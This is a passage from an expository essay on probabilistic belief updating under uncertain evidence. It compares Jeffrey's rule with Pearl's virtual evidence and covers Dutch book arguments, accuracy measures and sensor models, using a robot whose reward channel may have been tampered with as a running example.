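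This has the same form as Pearl's rule, with Gᵢ in place of λᵢ. For the cloth, the weights are about 3.74 for green, 1.34 for blue and 0.20 for violet, which are in the ratio 56:20:3. Suppose a second person starts with probabilities of 0.1 for green, 0.1 for blue and 0.8 for violet. If her glimpse gives her equally strong evidence, she should finish at 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24. She has no reason to adopt 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, which someone else reached from a different starting point.

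Two inputs commute if each has the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second. Wagner notes that this condition is also necessary, provided that enough combinations of the alternatives have positive probability. Jeffrey tried to simplify the method by dividing each new probability by the old one, without comparing alternatives. In one of his examples, using these quotients in the reverse order gives "probabilities" that add up to 441/437. He found that rescaling them fixes this, but never discussed the fix in print.

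Field went further and suggested that the weights measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the stimulus would then drive the agent towards certainty. With the figures for the cloth, ten identical glimpses by the same candle would raise the probability of green to about 0.99997, even though the light had not improved.

Wagner replies that one can keep Field's formula and drop the claim about stimuli. The Bayes factors then represent what the agent learns. It may learn almost nothing from a tenth look in the same light, so the factors for that look should be close to 1. That seems right, but someone then has to work out how much the agent learns from each look. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* explains why this is difficult. An experience can't have a fixed set of new probabilities, because the result should depend on the agent's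 earlier probabilities. It can't have a fixed set of Bayes factors either, partly because of Garber's objection and arguably also because the right response can depend on beliefs about things outside the partition, such as the lighting. Weisberg argued in 2009 that the problem has no solution.

A robot that gives every reward signal from one channel the same Bayes factor would face Garber's problem, because tampering can make all the signals wrong at the same time.

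### A resulting probability or a strength of evidence?

The two rules can give very different answers from the same reported confidence. In an example from *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018), 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads a patient's result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. A clear positive would raise the probability of disease to about 15%, and a clear negative would lower it to about 0.1%. Jeffrey's rule averages these with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives about 12%. Pearl's method treats the reading as 4:1 evidence for a positive result, which gives about 3%.

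Most of this gap arises because only about 6% of tests are positive, so evidence of 4:1 for a positive result raises its probability to just 20%. Reaching 80% would take evidence of about 64:1. If the reader can't make out anything and reports "50%", Pearl's method leaves the probability of disease at 1%, as it should, but Jeffrey's rule raises it to nearly 8%.

The rules don't conflict. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analysed and unified them, and Jacobs credits Chan and Darwiche with the translations between them. To turn a Jeffrey update into virtual evidence, an agent divides each new probability by the old one and uses the results as likelihoods. To go the other way, it applies the likelihoods and reads off the new probabilities.

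Chan and Darwiche say that the two methods differ in how their input is specified. Jeffrey's rule takes as input the evidence's effect on the agent's beliefs, which depends partly on what the agent believed before, while Pearl's method takes only the strength of the evidence. Jacobs prefers to say that Jeffrey's rule corrects the agent's beliefs and Pearl's method improves them, though he admits that this remains vague. He also objects that "effect on beliefs" doesn't fit Jeffrey's rule in general, because after the update in his example, the probability that a fresh test of the patient would be positive is only about 15%, not 80%. But the 80% was for the test already taken, and the agent does give that result a probability of 80%, so Chan and Darwiche's description still seems usable.

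*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* says that most earlier comparisons don't explain when each rule is appropriate. A reasonable test is whether the number the agent receives already takes account of everything else the agent knows. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) calls an input that does so "All Things Considered" and applies Jeffrey's rule to it. For example, a system may have a rule that one program should replace its probability for a shared variable with that of a better-informed program. The number it receives is already the resulting probability, so multiplying it into the old one would count some evidence twice.

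A number may also be a resulting probability because the agent knows that one of the alternatives occurred but not which one, as with the robot and its stored signal. *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting* (2013) distinguishes this case from an input that requires the alternatives to have certain probabilities, such as a new statistic about a population. The same formula applies in both cases.

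By contrast, someone who knows only how a device behaves can report only how strongly its output favours a hypothesis. In *Radical Probabilism*, a metallurgist tests an artefact that some people suspect aliens made. She says the test results would be four times as likely if the metal came from Earth. An anthropologist thinks the object's style favours aliens by 2:1. If the two judgments are independent, they combine to 2:1 in favour of Earth, so a prior of 3:1 for Earth becomes 6:1. Neither expert needed to know the prior. Demski adds that it might be better to ask the anthropologist for a final probability, because she probably has a well-informed prior, and then multiply in the metallurgist's evidence.

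Sensors are usually like the metallurgist. A sensor's maker can measure how often it gives each reading in each state, but these rates don't account for how common each state is where the agent will use the sensor. If a designer treats the sensor's output as the agent's probability after the update, the agent will discard its prior for the alternatives, as in the disease example.

When an agent has several readings, its update also depends on whether it evaluates them separately or together. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) links the separate approach to Jeffrey's rule and the joint one to Pearl's, and finds that the probabilities they assign to the same evidence can differ by more than 0.45. In Jacobs's example, squaring the chance of a single positive test gives about a 0.3% chance of two positives. If both tests are of the same patient and their errors are independent, the chance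 is about 1.1%, because a patient who has the disease is likely to test positive both times.

### The smallest change that fits

There is another argument for Jeffrey's rule, which is that it changes the agent's beliefs as little as the new probabilities allow. One standard measure of the change from an old distribution P to a new one Q is relative entropy. For each possible world w, take the logarithm of Q(w)/P(w), and average these using the new probabilities:

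D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w))

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For any partition, it splits into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/P(Eᵢ)) + Σ qᵢ D(Q(· | Eᵢ)‖P(· | Eᵢ))

The first sum depends only on the old and new probabilities of the alternatives, so the input fixes it. The second sum measures how much the distribution changes within each alternative. It cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when the conditional probabilities stay the same wherever qᵢ is positive. So the distribution with the least relative entropy is the rigid one, which Jeffrey's rule gives.

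The result does not depend much on the choice of measure. Swapping P and Q in the definition leads to the same rule if every qᵢ is positive. Jacobs shows that Jeffrey's rule also minimises total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, but other updates can achieve the same minimum. For example, the observer of the cloth could take as much of violet's lost probability as possible from the worlds in which violet cloth sells. The probability of a sale would then fall to 0.38 instead of 0.42, but the total variation would be 0.4 either way. Preferring 0.42 requires a reason to assume rigidity, meaning that the chance of a sale given each colour stays fixed.

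The argument therefore shows that Jeffrey's rule adds nothing to the input beyond the new probabilities of the alternatives. It doesn't show that those probabilities are right, or that the partition captures everything the agent has learned. If the cloth was also visibly frayed, the smallest change that fits the new colour probabilities is still wrong, because it ignores the fraying. A small change also doesn't always bring the agent closer to the truth, since the old beliefs may have been badly mistaken.

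Minimising change at each step also doesn't remove order dependence, because each step starts from the beliefs the last one produced. *Imaginary Kinematics* (2018) distinguishes fixed from not-fixed probabilistic evidence, a distinction that is critical when an agent revises its beliefs repeatedly. If the evidence is fixed, so that the hall and the kitchen must each end with a 60% probability of being clean, the agent should look for the smallest change that meets both conditions together. It can find this by alternating the two Jeffrey updates until the table stops changing. Whichever update came first, both rooms are then clean with probability 40.7%, each is the only clean one with probability 19.3%, and both are dirty with probability 20.7%. But if the inputs are readings from two independent sensors, each favouring "clean" by 3:2, the evidence is not fixed and there is no reason to hold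 either room at 60%. Each reading is also some evidence about the other room, so both should end at about 62%.

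## Can an agent that never becomes certain be led into a sure loss?

De Finetti's bookie makes all his bets at one moment. If he can bet again after the agent has learned something, he can exploit differences between its old and new beliefs. Philosophers have used such bets to argue that a rational agent must update by conditionalization, and later to argue for Jeffrey's rule.

### Betting before and after

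David Lewis devised the argument for conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The household example here uses numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Suppose an agent is about to learn whether a window is open, and nothing else. It gives an open window a probability of 0.2, and a dirty floor a probability of 0.5 conditional on the window being open. If it learned that the window was open, conditionalization would require it to give a dirty floor a probability of 0.5. But the agent plans to give it 0.6, and a bookie knows this.

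The bookie proposes three trades, each at a price that the agent considers fair at the time:

- Beforehand, the agent pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if the window is open.
- Also beforehand, it sells the bookie a ticket that pays $1 if the floor is dirty. The price is 50 cents, which the agent refunds if the window is closed.
- If the agent learns that the window is open, it pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the floor is dirty.

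| | 10-cent ticket | $1 ticket sold | $1 ticket bought | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window closed | −2¢ | 0 | no trade | −2¢ |
| Window open, floor dirty | +8¢ | −50¢ | +40¢ | −2¢ |
| Window open, floor clean | +8¢ | +50¢ | −60¢ | −2¢ |

If the window is open, the two $1 tickets cancel out, but the agent sold one for 50 cents and then bought the other for 60. The 10-cent ticket spreads this loss so that the agent also loses if the window is closed. If the agent planned to go to 0.4, the bookie would reverse the two $1 trades but still sell the agent the 10-cent ticket.

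The bookie has to know the agent's plan. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that an agent that chooses its new probabilities only after learning something isn't open to this scheme, however it chooses them. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes someone who buys a $1 bet on a proposition for 60 cents, later becomes less confident, and buys a $1 bet against it for 60 cents. She has paid $1.20 for two bets that will together pay exactly $1. This loss doesn't show that she was irrational to change her mind, because no one could have planned it without knowing more than she did. Her evidence might have made her more confident instead.

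The argument also assumes that the agent becomes certain of what it learns, and that the things it might learn exclude one another. Gallow shows that an agent that conditionalizes can suffer a sure loss if the things it might learn overlap. Suppose an object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, each with probability 1/3, and someone will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere. Whichever she learns, conditionalization raises her probability for a green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on a green sphere from her for 33 cents, then sell it back to her for 50 cents.

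She could avoid this by updating on the fact that she learned "green", and not just on the fact that the object is green. Gallow replies that if she can do this, her evidence was stronger than the example allows. He concludes that philosophers who treat every sure loss as irrational must accept that the right response to evidence depends partly on what else the agent might have learned.

### Jeffrey's rule and the bookie

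Suppose the agent only glimpses the window in poor light, which raises its probability that the window is open from 0.2 to 0.7. Armendt showed in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980) how a bookie could still profit if the agent planned to violate rigidity, the condition behind Jeffrey's rule.

As before, the agent starts by selling a $1 ticket on a dirty floor for 50 cents, refundable if the window is closed. After the glimpse, its probability of a dirty floor given an open window is 0.6 instead of 0.5, so it buys an identical ticket for 60 cents, also refundable if the window is closed. It loses 10 cents if the window is open and breaks even otherwise. To make the loss certain, the bookie also sells the agent, at the start, a ticket that costs 1 cent and pays 5 cents if the window is open. The agent now loses 6 cents if the window is open and 1 cent if it isn't.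 The calculation doesn't use the 0.7, so the bookie doesn't need to know how convincing the glimpse will be.

Armendt needs more information if the agent's conditional probability sometimes goes up and sometimes down, depending on how confident it becomes about the window. His bets then also require the assumption that, given that the window is open, the agent's future confidence that it is open makes no difference to the probability of a dirty floor. He finds this plausible for most propositions. For example, if a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is 1/2, even if the agent is about to become fairly sure that the coin is biased. But the assumption can fail for propositions about anything correlated with the agent's own beliefs.

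Tampering is often one of these. In the example of the room and the reward channel, the robot's prior probability for tampering is 0.05, whether the room is clean or dirty. But if the room is dirty and the robot is going to become 86% confident that it is clean, the channel must have sent a 1, which raises the probability of tampering to 0.34. A robot that applied Jeffrey's rule to "clean" and "dirty" alone would keep the probability of tampering given a dirty room at 0.05, which Armendt's argument gives it no reason to do.

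Brian Skyrms published another betting argument for Jeffrey's rule in 1987. In Gallow's account, an input first shifts the agent's probabilities for a set of alternatives, and then the agent learns which of them is true. Lewis's argument covers the second step, so the agent must conditionalize there to avoid a sure loss. It must also keep its conditional probabilities fixed during the first step, or a set of bets spanning both steps can guarantee it a loss. Gallow says the argument applies to an agent that never learns which alternative is true only if we also assume that such an agent should update as if it were going to find out.

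That is a large assumption about an agent that never becomes certain. The bookie also cannot settle Armendt's bets unless someone establishes whether the window was open. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) explicitly assumes, when he treats beliefs as ordinary probabilities, that the truth about everything eventually comes out, "perhaps on Judgment Day".

### Today's belief and tomorrow's

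There is a more general requirement that doesn't mention evidence at all. The agent's probability for A today should equal the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it now thinks each of them is:

P_today(A) = Σ x × P_today(P_tomorrow(A) = x)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the robot's successive probabilities for a clean room form one. Before the first signal, the robot's probability is 0.5. It expects the signal to raise this to 0.862 with probability 0.525 or lower it to 0.1 with probability 0.475, and the weighted average of the two is 0.5.

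*Radical Probabilism* contains a simple betting proof. Suppose the robot's probability that a room is clean is 0.6 today, but it expects that probability to average 0.5 tomorrow. It will sell a ticket for 50 cents that pays tomorrow's probability in dollars, and buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the room is clean. If its probability tomorrow is x, it pays x dollars on the ticket it sold and can sell back the ticket it bought for x dollars, now a fair price. These payments cancel out, so the robot loses the 10-cent difference between the original ticket prices. If the robot expects its probability to rise, a bookie can reverse the trades.

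This argument is better suited than Armendt's to an agent that never becomes certain about the room, because the bookie only needs to know the robot's probability tomorrow, and no one has to find out whether the room is clean.

Skyrms derives the requirement from a stronger one, that today's probability for A, given that tomorrow's will be x, should also be x. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's probability for a clean room is 0.8, and a second pays $1 only if the room is also clean. Both tickets will be worthless tomorrow unless the probability is 0.8, in which case the first will be worth $1 and the second 80 cents. The second ticket must therefore cost 80% as much as the first today, or a trader could make a certain profit. Demski warns that the stronger requirement fails in some cases that logical induction handles with a weaker one.

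Skyrms points out that an agent can follow Jeffrey's rule and still break the expectation condition. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.5 to the room being clean and plans to raise it to 0.8 after its next glance, whatever it sees. It can keep all its conditional probabilities fixed and still lose 30 cents on each $1 ticket. Coherence requires Jeffrey's rule only if the agent learns about the chosen alternatives and nothing else. In Skyrms's example, q has probability 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if p is false. If the agent's probability for p tomorrow is 0.7, its probability for q must be 0.69.

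### Changes that are not learning

Philosophers call this kind of trust in one's future beliefs Reflection. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) argues that rationality does not require it. In his example, a man is certain that he couldn't drive safely after ten drinks, but he knows that if he has ten drinks tonight, he'll be certain that he can. He thinks there is a 50% chance he will have them. If he averaged over the beliefs he might have tonight, he would now have to believe there is a 50% chance that he could drive safely after ten drinks, which is absurd.

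The bookie's scheme still works in theory, since he can buy tickets from the man while he is sober and sell them back at a much higher price when he is drunk. Maher objects that the man would see this coming, and *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms, 1993) discusses this objection. If the man knows that he will later make a bad trade, he can refuse the bet that would make it costly without changing his mind about his driving.

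Demski makes a similar point about a psychedelic pill that rewrites a person's beliefs. The person trusts the results of thinking she regards as sound, but the pill interrupts that thinking, so she has no reason to trust what she will believe after taking it. The expectation condition should therefore apply only to changes that the agent regards as learning. If the robot expects an intruder to alter its memory tonight and leave it certain that the room is clean, it shouldn't become more confident of that now. Similarly, the traveller to Shangri-La expects to lose her certainty about the mountain road on arrival but has no reason to doubt it on the way.

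The condition doesn't give the agent a way to identify interference, because the agent must already have decided which changes count as learning. Demski admits that people usually can't specify which of their own ways of thinking they would endorse. A designer would have to build some version of that judgment into the agent, and it could be wrong.

Philosophers also disagree about why a sure loss should count against someone who breaks conditionalization but not against Maher's drinker. Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to separate the two kinds of case. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that her test sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Gallow reports that David Christensen and Timothy Williamson hold instead that an agent's beliefs can be perfectly rational even if they leave it open to losses over time.

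### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey did not intend his rule to be the only alternative to conditionalization. He called his broader view radical probabilism. Demski reconstructs it by listing five assumptions behind the classical Bayesian view:

- A rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
- At any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
- Only observations give it reason to change them.
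- It becomes certain of whatever it observes.
- Its probabilities conditional on the observation stay the same.

Radical probabilism keeps the first two and replaces the others with the requirement that no bookie can guarantee himself a profit. This allows almost any single change of mind, though the agent still can't raise a probability from zero.

The agent doesn't need a fixed update rule to avoid a sure loss, because the bookie can guarantee one only by knowing in advance how the agent will update. Demski argues that a computer program's updates can be unpredictable even though it follows a formula, because an agent may know the formula and still be unable to foresee the result of a long computation. For example, it might run a test that shows a number is very likely to be prime. The agent then has good reason to change its probabilities, even though it has observed nothing new in the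 outside world and still isn't certain of the answer.

Someone with a faster computer could foresee the result and take the agent's money. This wouldn't show that the agent was irrational, because sure-loss arguments don't allow the bookie to know more than the agent does. It could still be a practical problem if opponents had a copy of the agent's program.

Radical probabilism also requires beliefs to settle down eventually. If the agent's probability for a proposition kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a bookie could repeatedly buy tickets when they were cheap and sell them back when they were expensive. Ordinary Bayesian updating can lead to this behaviour. Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses about a channel, that it sends a 1 on 40% of steps and that it sends a 1 on 60%, and starts by giving them equal probability. If the channel actually sends 0s and 1s at random with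 equal probability, the numbers of 0s and 1s received will keep becoming equal. Each time they do, the robot's probability for the 60% hypothesis returns to 0.5, and the next signal moves it to 0.4 or 0.6.

The robot's beliefs rule this out, since it gave such a channel a probability of zero. But designers can't list every way a channel might behave, and Demski wants beliefs to converge even if the truth isn't on the list.

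Bradley adds that a change in conditional beliefs can be basic, meaning that no factual information the agent has learned explains it. Such a change still fits Jeffrey's rule if the alternatives are fine enough. Skyrms and Demski both note that any update fits the rule if each alternative is a single possible world. The rule constrains an agent only when at least one alternative contains several possible worlds.

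### Jeffrey's rule and Freya's bacteria

An agent can avoid some kinds of sure loss and still move steadily away from the truth. *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin, 2019) gives the example of Freya, a microbiologist who knows that her sample contains either strain A or strain B. One characteristic appears in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Freya at first considers the strains equally likely, but the sample is strain B. She inspects 40 different parts, and after each inspection she is 70% sure that she saw the characteristic.

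Trpin calls an input non-misleading if it leaves the true alternative more probable than the false one. All 40 of Freya's inputs are non-misleading, but updating on them by Jeffrey's rule makes her 99% confident in strain A. Strain B always has the characteristic, so each time she gives the characteristic's absence a probability of 0.3, all of that probability goes to strain A.

A high prior for strain B doesn't help for long. If she starts 99% sure of it, two inspections bring her down to 53%. Greater confidence in what she sees helps only partly. If each inspection leaves her 90% sure of what she saw, her probability for strain B levels off at 60%, however many parts she inspects.

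Her confidence can also vary. In another version, the five strains show the characteristic in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their parts. The sample is the 100% strain, and her confidence alternates between 0.9 and 0.6. After 250 inspections she is 99% sure that it is the 75% strain, because 0.75 is her average confidence.

The trouble comes from fixing the result of each update instead of the strength of the evidence. Before the first inspection, Freya's probability for the characteristic is 0.875, or odds of 7:1. To end at 0.7, or 7:3, she needs evidence of 3:1 against it. So the input points away from the truth even though it leaves the true alternative more probable. If her instrument really provides evidence of 7:3 in favour each time, and its errors are independent, she should multiply the odds as Pearl recommends. Her probability for strain B then changes very differently:

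| Inspections | Jeffrey's rule, ending at 70% each time | Virtual evidence of 7:3 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

Trpin considers the objection that Freya's evidence is misleading relative to her prior, and replies with an example about dice. One die has six blue faces, and the other has four blue and two red. The all-blue die is in use, but the observer gives this a probability of only 0.01. After each roll, she is 70% sure that she saw blue. This time the inputs point towards the truth, because they raise her probability for the all-blue die, but that probability never gets above 0.1. This seems to be the same problem again. As her prior probability for blue approaches 0.7, an input that sets it to 0.7 changes her probabilities less and less, even though the light is just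 as good as before.

Trpin argues from his cases that protection from sure loss isn't enough to justify Jeffrey's rule. But Freya isn't protected if she can foresee that she will be 70% sure after her first inspection. She would pay 87.5 cents today for a ticket worth $1 if the characteristic is present, then sell it for 70 cents tomorrow. The expectation condition rules this out, but it gives no protection if the run of 70% readings comes as a surprise.

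Trpin sees promise in one remedy, which is to drop the assumption that the same experience should lead everyone to the same probabilities. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a die is all blue shouldn't become only 50% sure because of a murky photograph that could show either colour. But Trpin worries that the rule will no longer give agents much guidance if they may decide case by case when an input is significant enough to use.

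### Accuracy instead of money

Some philosophers would rather judge an update rule by how close it brings beliefs to the truth. In 2010 Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew measured inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth, counting a true possibility as 1 and a false one as 0. They found that, given its old beliefs and the new probabilities of the alternatives, the agent should expect the least inaccuracy if it adds or subtracts the same amount from the probability of every possible world within an alternative, stopping at zero. Jeffrey's rule instead multiplies those probabilities by the same factor.

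The difference is large for the cloth seen by candlelight. Suppose there are six possible worlds, one for each combination of colour and whether the cloth sells. The glimpse cuts the probability of violet from 0.4 to 0.05. Before the glimpse, "violet and sold" had probability 0.32 and "violet and unsold" had 0.08. Subtracting equal amounts reduces "violet and unsold" to zero and leaves 0.05 for "violet and sold". So a glimpse of the colour makes the observer certain that the cloth will sell if it is violet. Jeffrey's rule would keep that probability at 0.8.

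Ben Levinstein replied in 2012 that this way of updating is irrational, and he blamed the Brier score. If we measure inaccuracy by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true world, the same method leads to Jeffrey's rule. Levinstein's choice seems better for an agent that should keep every possibility open, because Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule can give a possibility zero probability even when the input rules nothing out.

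### When free evidence is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that conditionalizes should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. Paul Graves extended the result to Jeffrey's rule in 1989.

Suppose cleaning a room costs the robot 30 cents and leaving it dirty costs $1. If the robot thinks the room is clean with probability 0.5, it should clean, since doing nothing has an expected cost of 50 cents. Suppose it can first take a free glance, which is equally likely to move that probability to 0.8 or to 0.2. At 0.8 it will leave the room alone, at an expected cost of 20 cents. At 0.2 it will clean, for 30 cents. The expected cost with the glance is therefore 25 cents, so the glance saves 5 cents on average even though it never makes the robot certain.

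The general proof works the same way. The robot could always ignore the glance and clean anyway, and it skips the cleaning only when that looks better under its new beliefs. But it can approve of this plan now only if it trusts those new beliefs. If an intruder will set its probability to 0.8 whatever the state of the room, the robot will skip the cleaning and expect a cost of 20 cents. Under its present beliefs, the expected cost of skipping is 50 cents, and it should be willing to pay up to 20 cents to avoid the signal.

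## Should the agent be certain of the raw signal and doubt only its source?

An engineer could reply that a robot doesn't need uncertain evidence. Its camera may misrepresent a scene, but its program still receives a definite string of bits, and the robot can be certain of that string while doubting everything it seems to show. The robot would then conditionalize on "the program received a 1", which leaves open whether the room is clean and even whether the channel sent a 1.

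The agent then represents all its doubt in a sensor model, which gives the probability of each raw signal given the state of the world and the state of the sensor. The likelihoods in the example of the room and the reward channel form a small sensor model.

Engineers use this structure in partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The agent keeps a probability b(s) for each hidden state s. When it takes an action a and receives an observation o, it updates to

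b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over every s. O is the sensor model, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to one. The agent never doubts o, but s can include both the room and the condition of the sensor.

Letting the state change also means that a single 0 no longer makes the robot rule out tampering forever, as it did in the original example. Suppose that between signals there is a 1% chance that someone tampers with an intact channel. A 0 still shows that the channel is intact now, but before the next signal the sum over T raises the probability of tampering from zero to 0.01. The robot still can't reconsider whether the channel was intact when the 0 arrived.

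### Signals as bare tags

Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, arrives at a similar design by asking how to build a robot that searches for objects such as mushrooms. The robot's light sensors give the same signal for a red cube under white light as for a white cube under red light. If the designer gave these two causes fixed probabilities whenever the signal arrived, the robot would lose anything it had already learned about the lamp. A Jeffrey update that takes a sensor's output as the final probability has the same fault. The designer should instead fix the likelihood of the signal given each cause.

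Schwarz then makes the likelihoods part of the robot's own probabilities, so that experience can change them too. With this change, updating with the sensor model is the same as conditionalizing on the signal.

Schwarz thinks this doesn't require the robot to have beliefs about electrical events in its own wiring. The designer can add bare tags, such as "A", "B" and "C", to the robot's space of possibilities, so that each possibility pairs a state of the world with a tag. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag. Schwarz calls the tags "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers, because they don't have to describe anything. Their probabilities encode how the robot will change its beliefs about the world when each signal arrives.

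On this view, the robot's beliefs about the world usually change by Jeffrey's rule, and no ordinary proposition has to become certain. The tags supply the new probabilities that Jeffrey left unexplained. They also deal with Garber's problem of the repeated glimpse. In Schwarz's example, the robot starts with probability 1/3 for each of three colours of cloth. The tag has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue, so one look raises the probability of green to 1/2. A second look from the same position will almost certainly produce the same tag, whatever the colour. If the tag's probability is now 0.98 for green cloth and 0.94 for the other colours, the probability of green rises only to 0.51.

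The result depends on sensible priors. Schwarz points out that a robot with strange expectations about its tags could become confident after one look that the cloth is red, and after the next that it is blue.

### When a larger space exists

An agent that uses Jeffrey's rule without tags may still behave as if it had tags. In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved exactly when this is possible. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) restates and extends their theorem.

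Suppose an agent's probabilities change from P_old to P_new. The question is whether there is a larger space of possibilities that agrees with P_old about every original possible world ω, and that contains some event E such that conditionalizing on E gives P_new. Diaconis and Zabell showed that there is one exactly when some number B, at least 1, satisfies

P_new(ω) ≤ B × P_old(ω) for every ω

If there are finitely many worlds, this means only that no world goes from probability zero to a positive probability.

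If conditionalizing on E gives P_new, then P_old(ω) is at least the probability of ω and E together, which is P(E) × P_new(ω). So the inequality holds with B = 1/P(E). Conversely, if the inequality holds, we can introduce a new event E whose probability in each world ω is P_new(ω) / (B × P_old(ω)). Because of the inequality, this probability never exceeds one, and by Bayes' theorem, conditionalizing on E gives P_new.

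For the cloth seen by candlelight, the smallest possible B is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The invented event has probability 1 if the cloth is green, about 0.36 if it is blue and about 0.05 if it is violet. These probabilities are in the ratio 56:20:3, the same as Field's weights, so the invented event is the one that Pearl's virtual evidence left unspecified.

Huttegger connects this with an automaton that Brian Skyrms described. Its engineer sees probabilities shift without any proposition becoming certain, but the automaton may be conditionalizing on propositions in a machine language that the engineer can't read.

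The theorem is very permissive because it considers one change at a time. A robot that plans to raise its probability for a clean room from 0.5 to 0.8, whatever it sees, satisfies the inequality. Huttegger therefore considers all the new probabilities the agent might adopt. He proves that a single larger space can represent all these changes as conditionalization on events, exactly one of which will occur, if and only if the old probabilities are a weighted average of the possible new ones. This generalizes the expectation condition from the betting arguments. The robot fails it because its new probability is always 0.8, which cannot average to 0.5.

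Even this condition doesn't show that the agent is learning properly. Huttegger discusses an agent that will end up with one of two sets of beliefs and, whichever it has, will be 90% sure that it has the other. If it gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 beforehand, its prior is an average of the two, so a suitable larger space exists. But the events in that space may be purely mathematical, with no connection to anything the agent could detect. Huttegger concludes that the existence of such a space is at best necessary for rational learning.

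So an engineer can't use the theorem to show that Jeffrey's rule is harmless. They have to work out what sensor model each Jeffrey update implies and whether that model is any good.

### Learning that the channel was broken

Undermining is a good test because it concerns evidence about the source of an earlier input. Suppose the robot receives a 1, which raises its probability that the room is clean to 0.86. An engineer then proves to the robot that someone had tampered with the channel. Since a tampered channel sends a 1 whether or not the room is clean, that probability should return to 0.5.

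With the sensor model, it does. After the signal, "clean and tampered" and "dirty and tampered" each have probability 0.048. Conditioning on tampering removes the other two rows and leaves these two equally likely.

Suppose instead that the robot applies Jeffrey's rule to "clean" and "dirty" alone, and sets them to 0.86 and 0.14. The rule keeps the probability of tampering at 0.05 whether the room is clean or dirty. Because the two are still independent, the robot's probability for a clean room stays at 0.86 when it learns about the tampering, even though it now knows that the signal that produced this belief was worthless.

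In the larger space, the robot could reproduce this Jeffrey update by conditionalizing on an event that has probability 1 if the room is clean and 0.16 if it is dirty, whether or not someone has tampered with the channel. The robot goes wrong because it updates as if its sensor model treated tampering as irrelevant.

In *The Art of Learning*, Konek gives the human example of a man who feels a tingling in his left arm and fears a heart attack. A stranger then points out that he has been leaning on his elbow for an hour. Before the tingling, leaning on his elbow had no bearing on his risk of a heart attack, but now it explains the tingling away, so it should reduce his fear.

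Konek proves that Jeffrey's rule can't produce this result if the man applies it to "heart attack" and "no heart attack". Suppose a possible underminer D is independent of each alternative Eᵢ before the update, so that P_old(D | Eᵢ) = P_old(D). Rigidity keeps these conditional probabilities the same, so D is still equally probable given every alternative. By Bayes' theorem, learning D after the update then changes none of the alternatives' probabilities.

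A finer partition repairs this example, but the same proof applies to the new partition. If the robot's designers apply Jeffrey's rule to all four combinations of room and channel, with the new probabilities 0.814, 0.090, 0.048 and 0.048, learning about tampering returns the probability of "clean" to 0.5. But suppose strong sunlight also makes the channel send a 1 whatever the state of the room, and is independent of the four combinations. If the robot learns that the sun was shining on the sensor, its probability of "clean" should return to 0.5, but the four-way update leaves it at 0.86.

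The designers could split every cell again according to the sunlight, then think of something else that might affect the sensor. According to Konek, Jonathan Weisberg objects that almost every experience introduces new underminers of this kind, so Jeffrey's rule is almost never appropriate. A partition into single possible worlds would avoid the problem, but the rule would then place no constraint on the update.

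David Christensen made the related objection that the effect of an experience should depend on background beliefs, whereas Jeffrey's rule takes that effect as given. According to Konek, Jeffrey was comfortable with this because he thought people learn to respond to experience through training that formal theories needn't describe. That may be reasonable for a pathologist looking through a microscope, but it doesn't help a designer who has to write the program that produces the new probabilities. In the repaired example, the four numbers came from the sensor model.

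A sensor model can also leave out sunlight, and then the robot won't treat sunlight as an underminer either. The advantage of a sensor model is that the designer only has to specify how sunlight affects the signal. Conditionalizing on the signal then makes sunlight relevant to the robot's beliefs about the room.

Konek's rule, J-Kon, works in much the same way but doesn't require the agent to have had opinions about the signal beforehand. After an experience, the agent estimates how likely that experience would have been in each possible world, multiplies its old probabilities by these estimates, and rescales them. J-Kon agrees with Jeffrey's rule only if the estimate is the same for every possible world within each alternative. The two-way partition of the room fails this condition, since a dirty room produces a 1 with probability 0.1 if the channel is intact and with probability 1 if it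 isn't.

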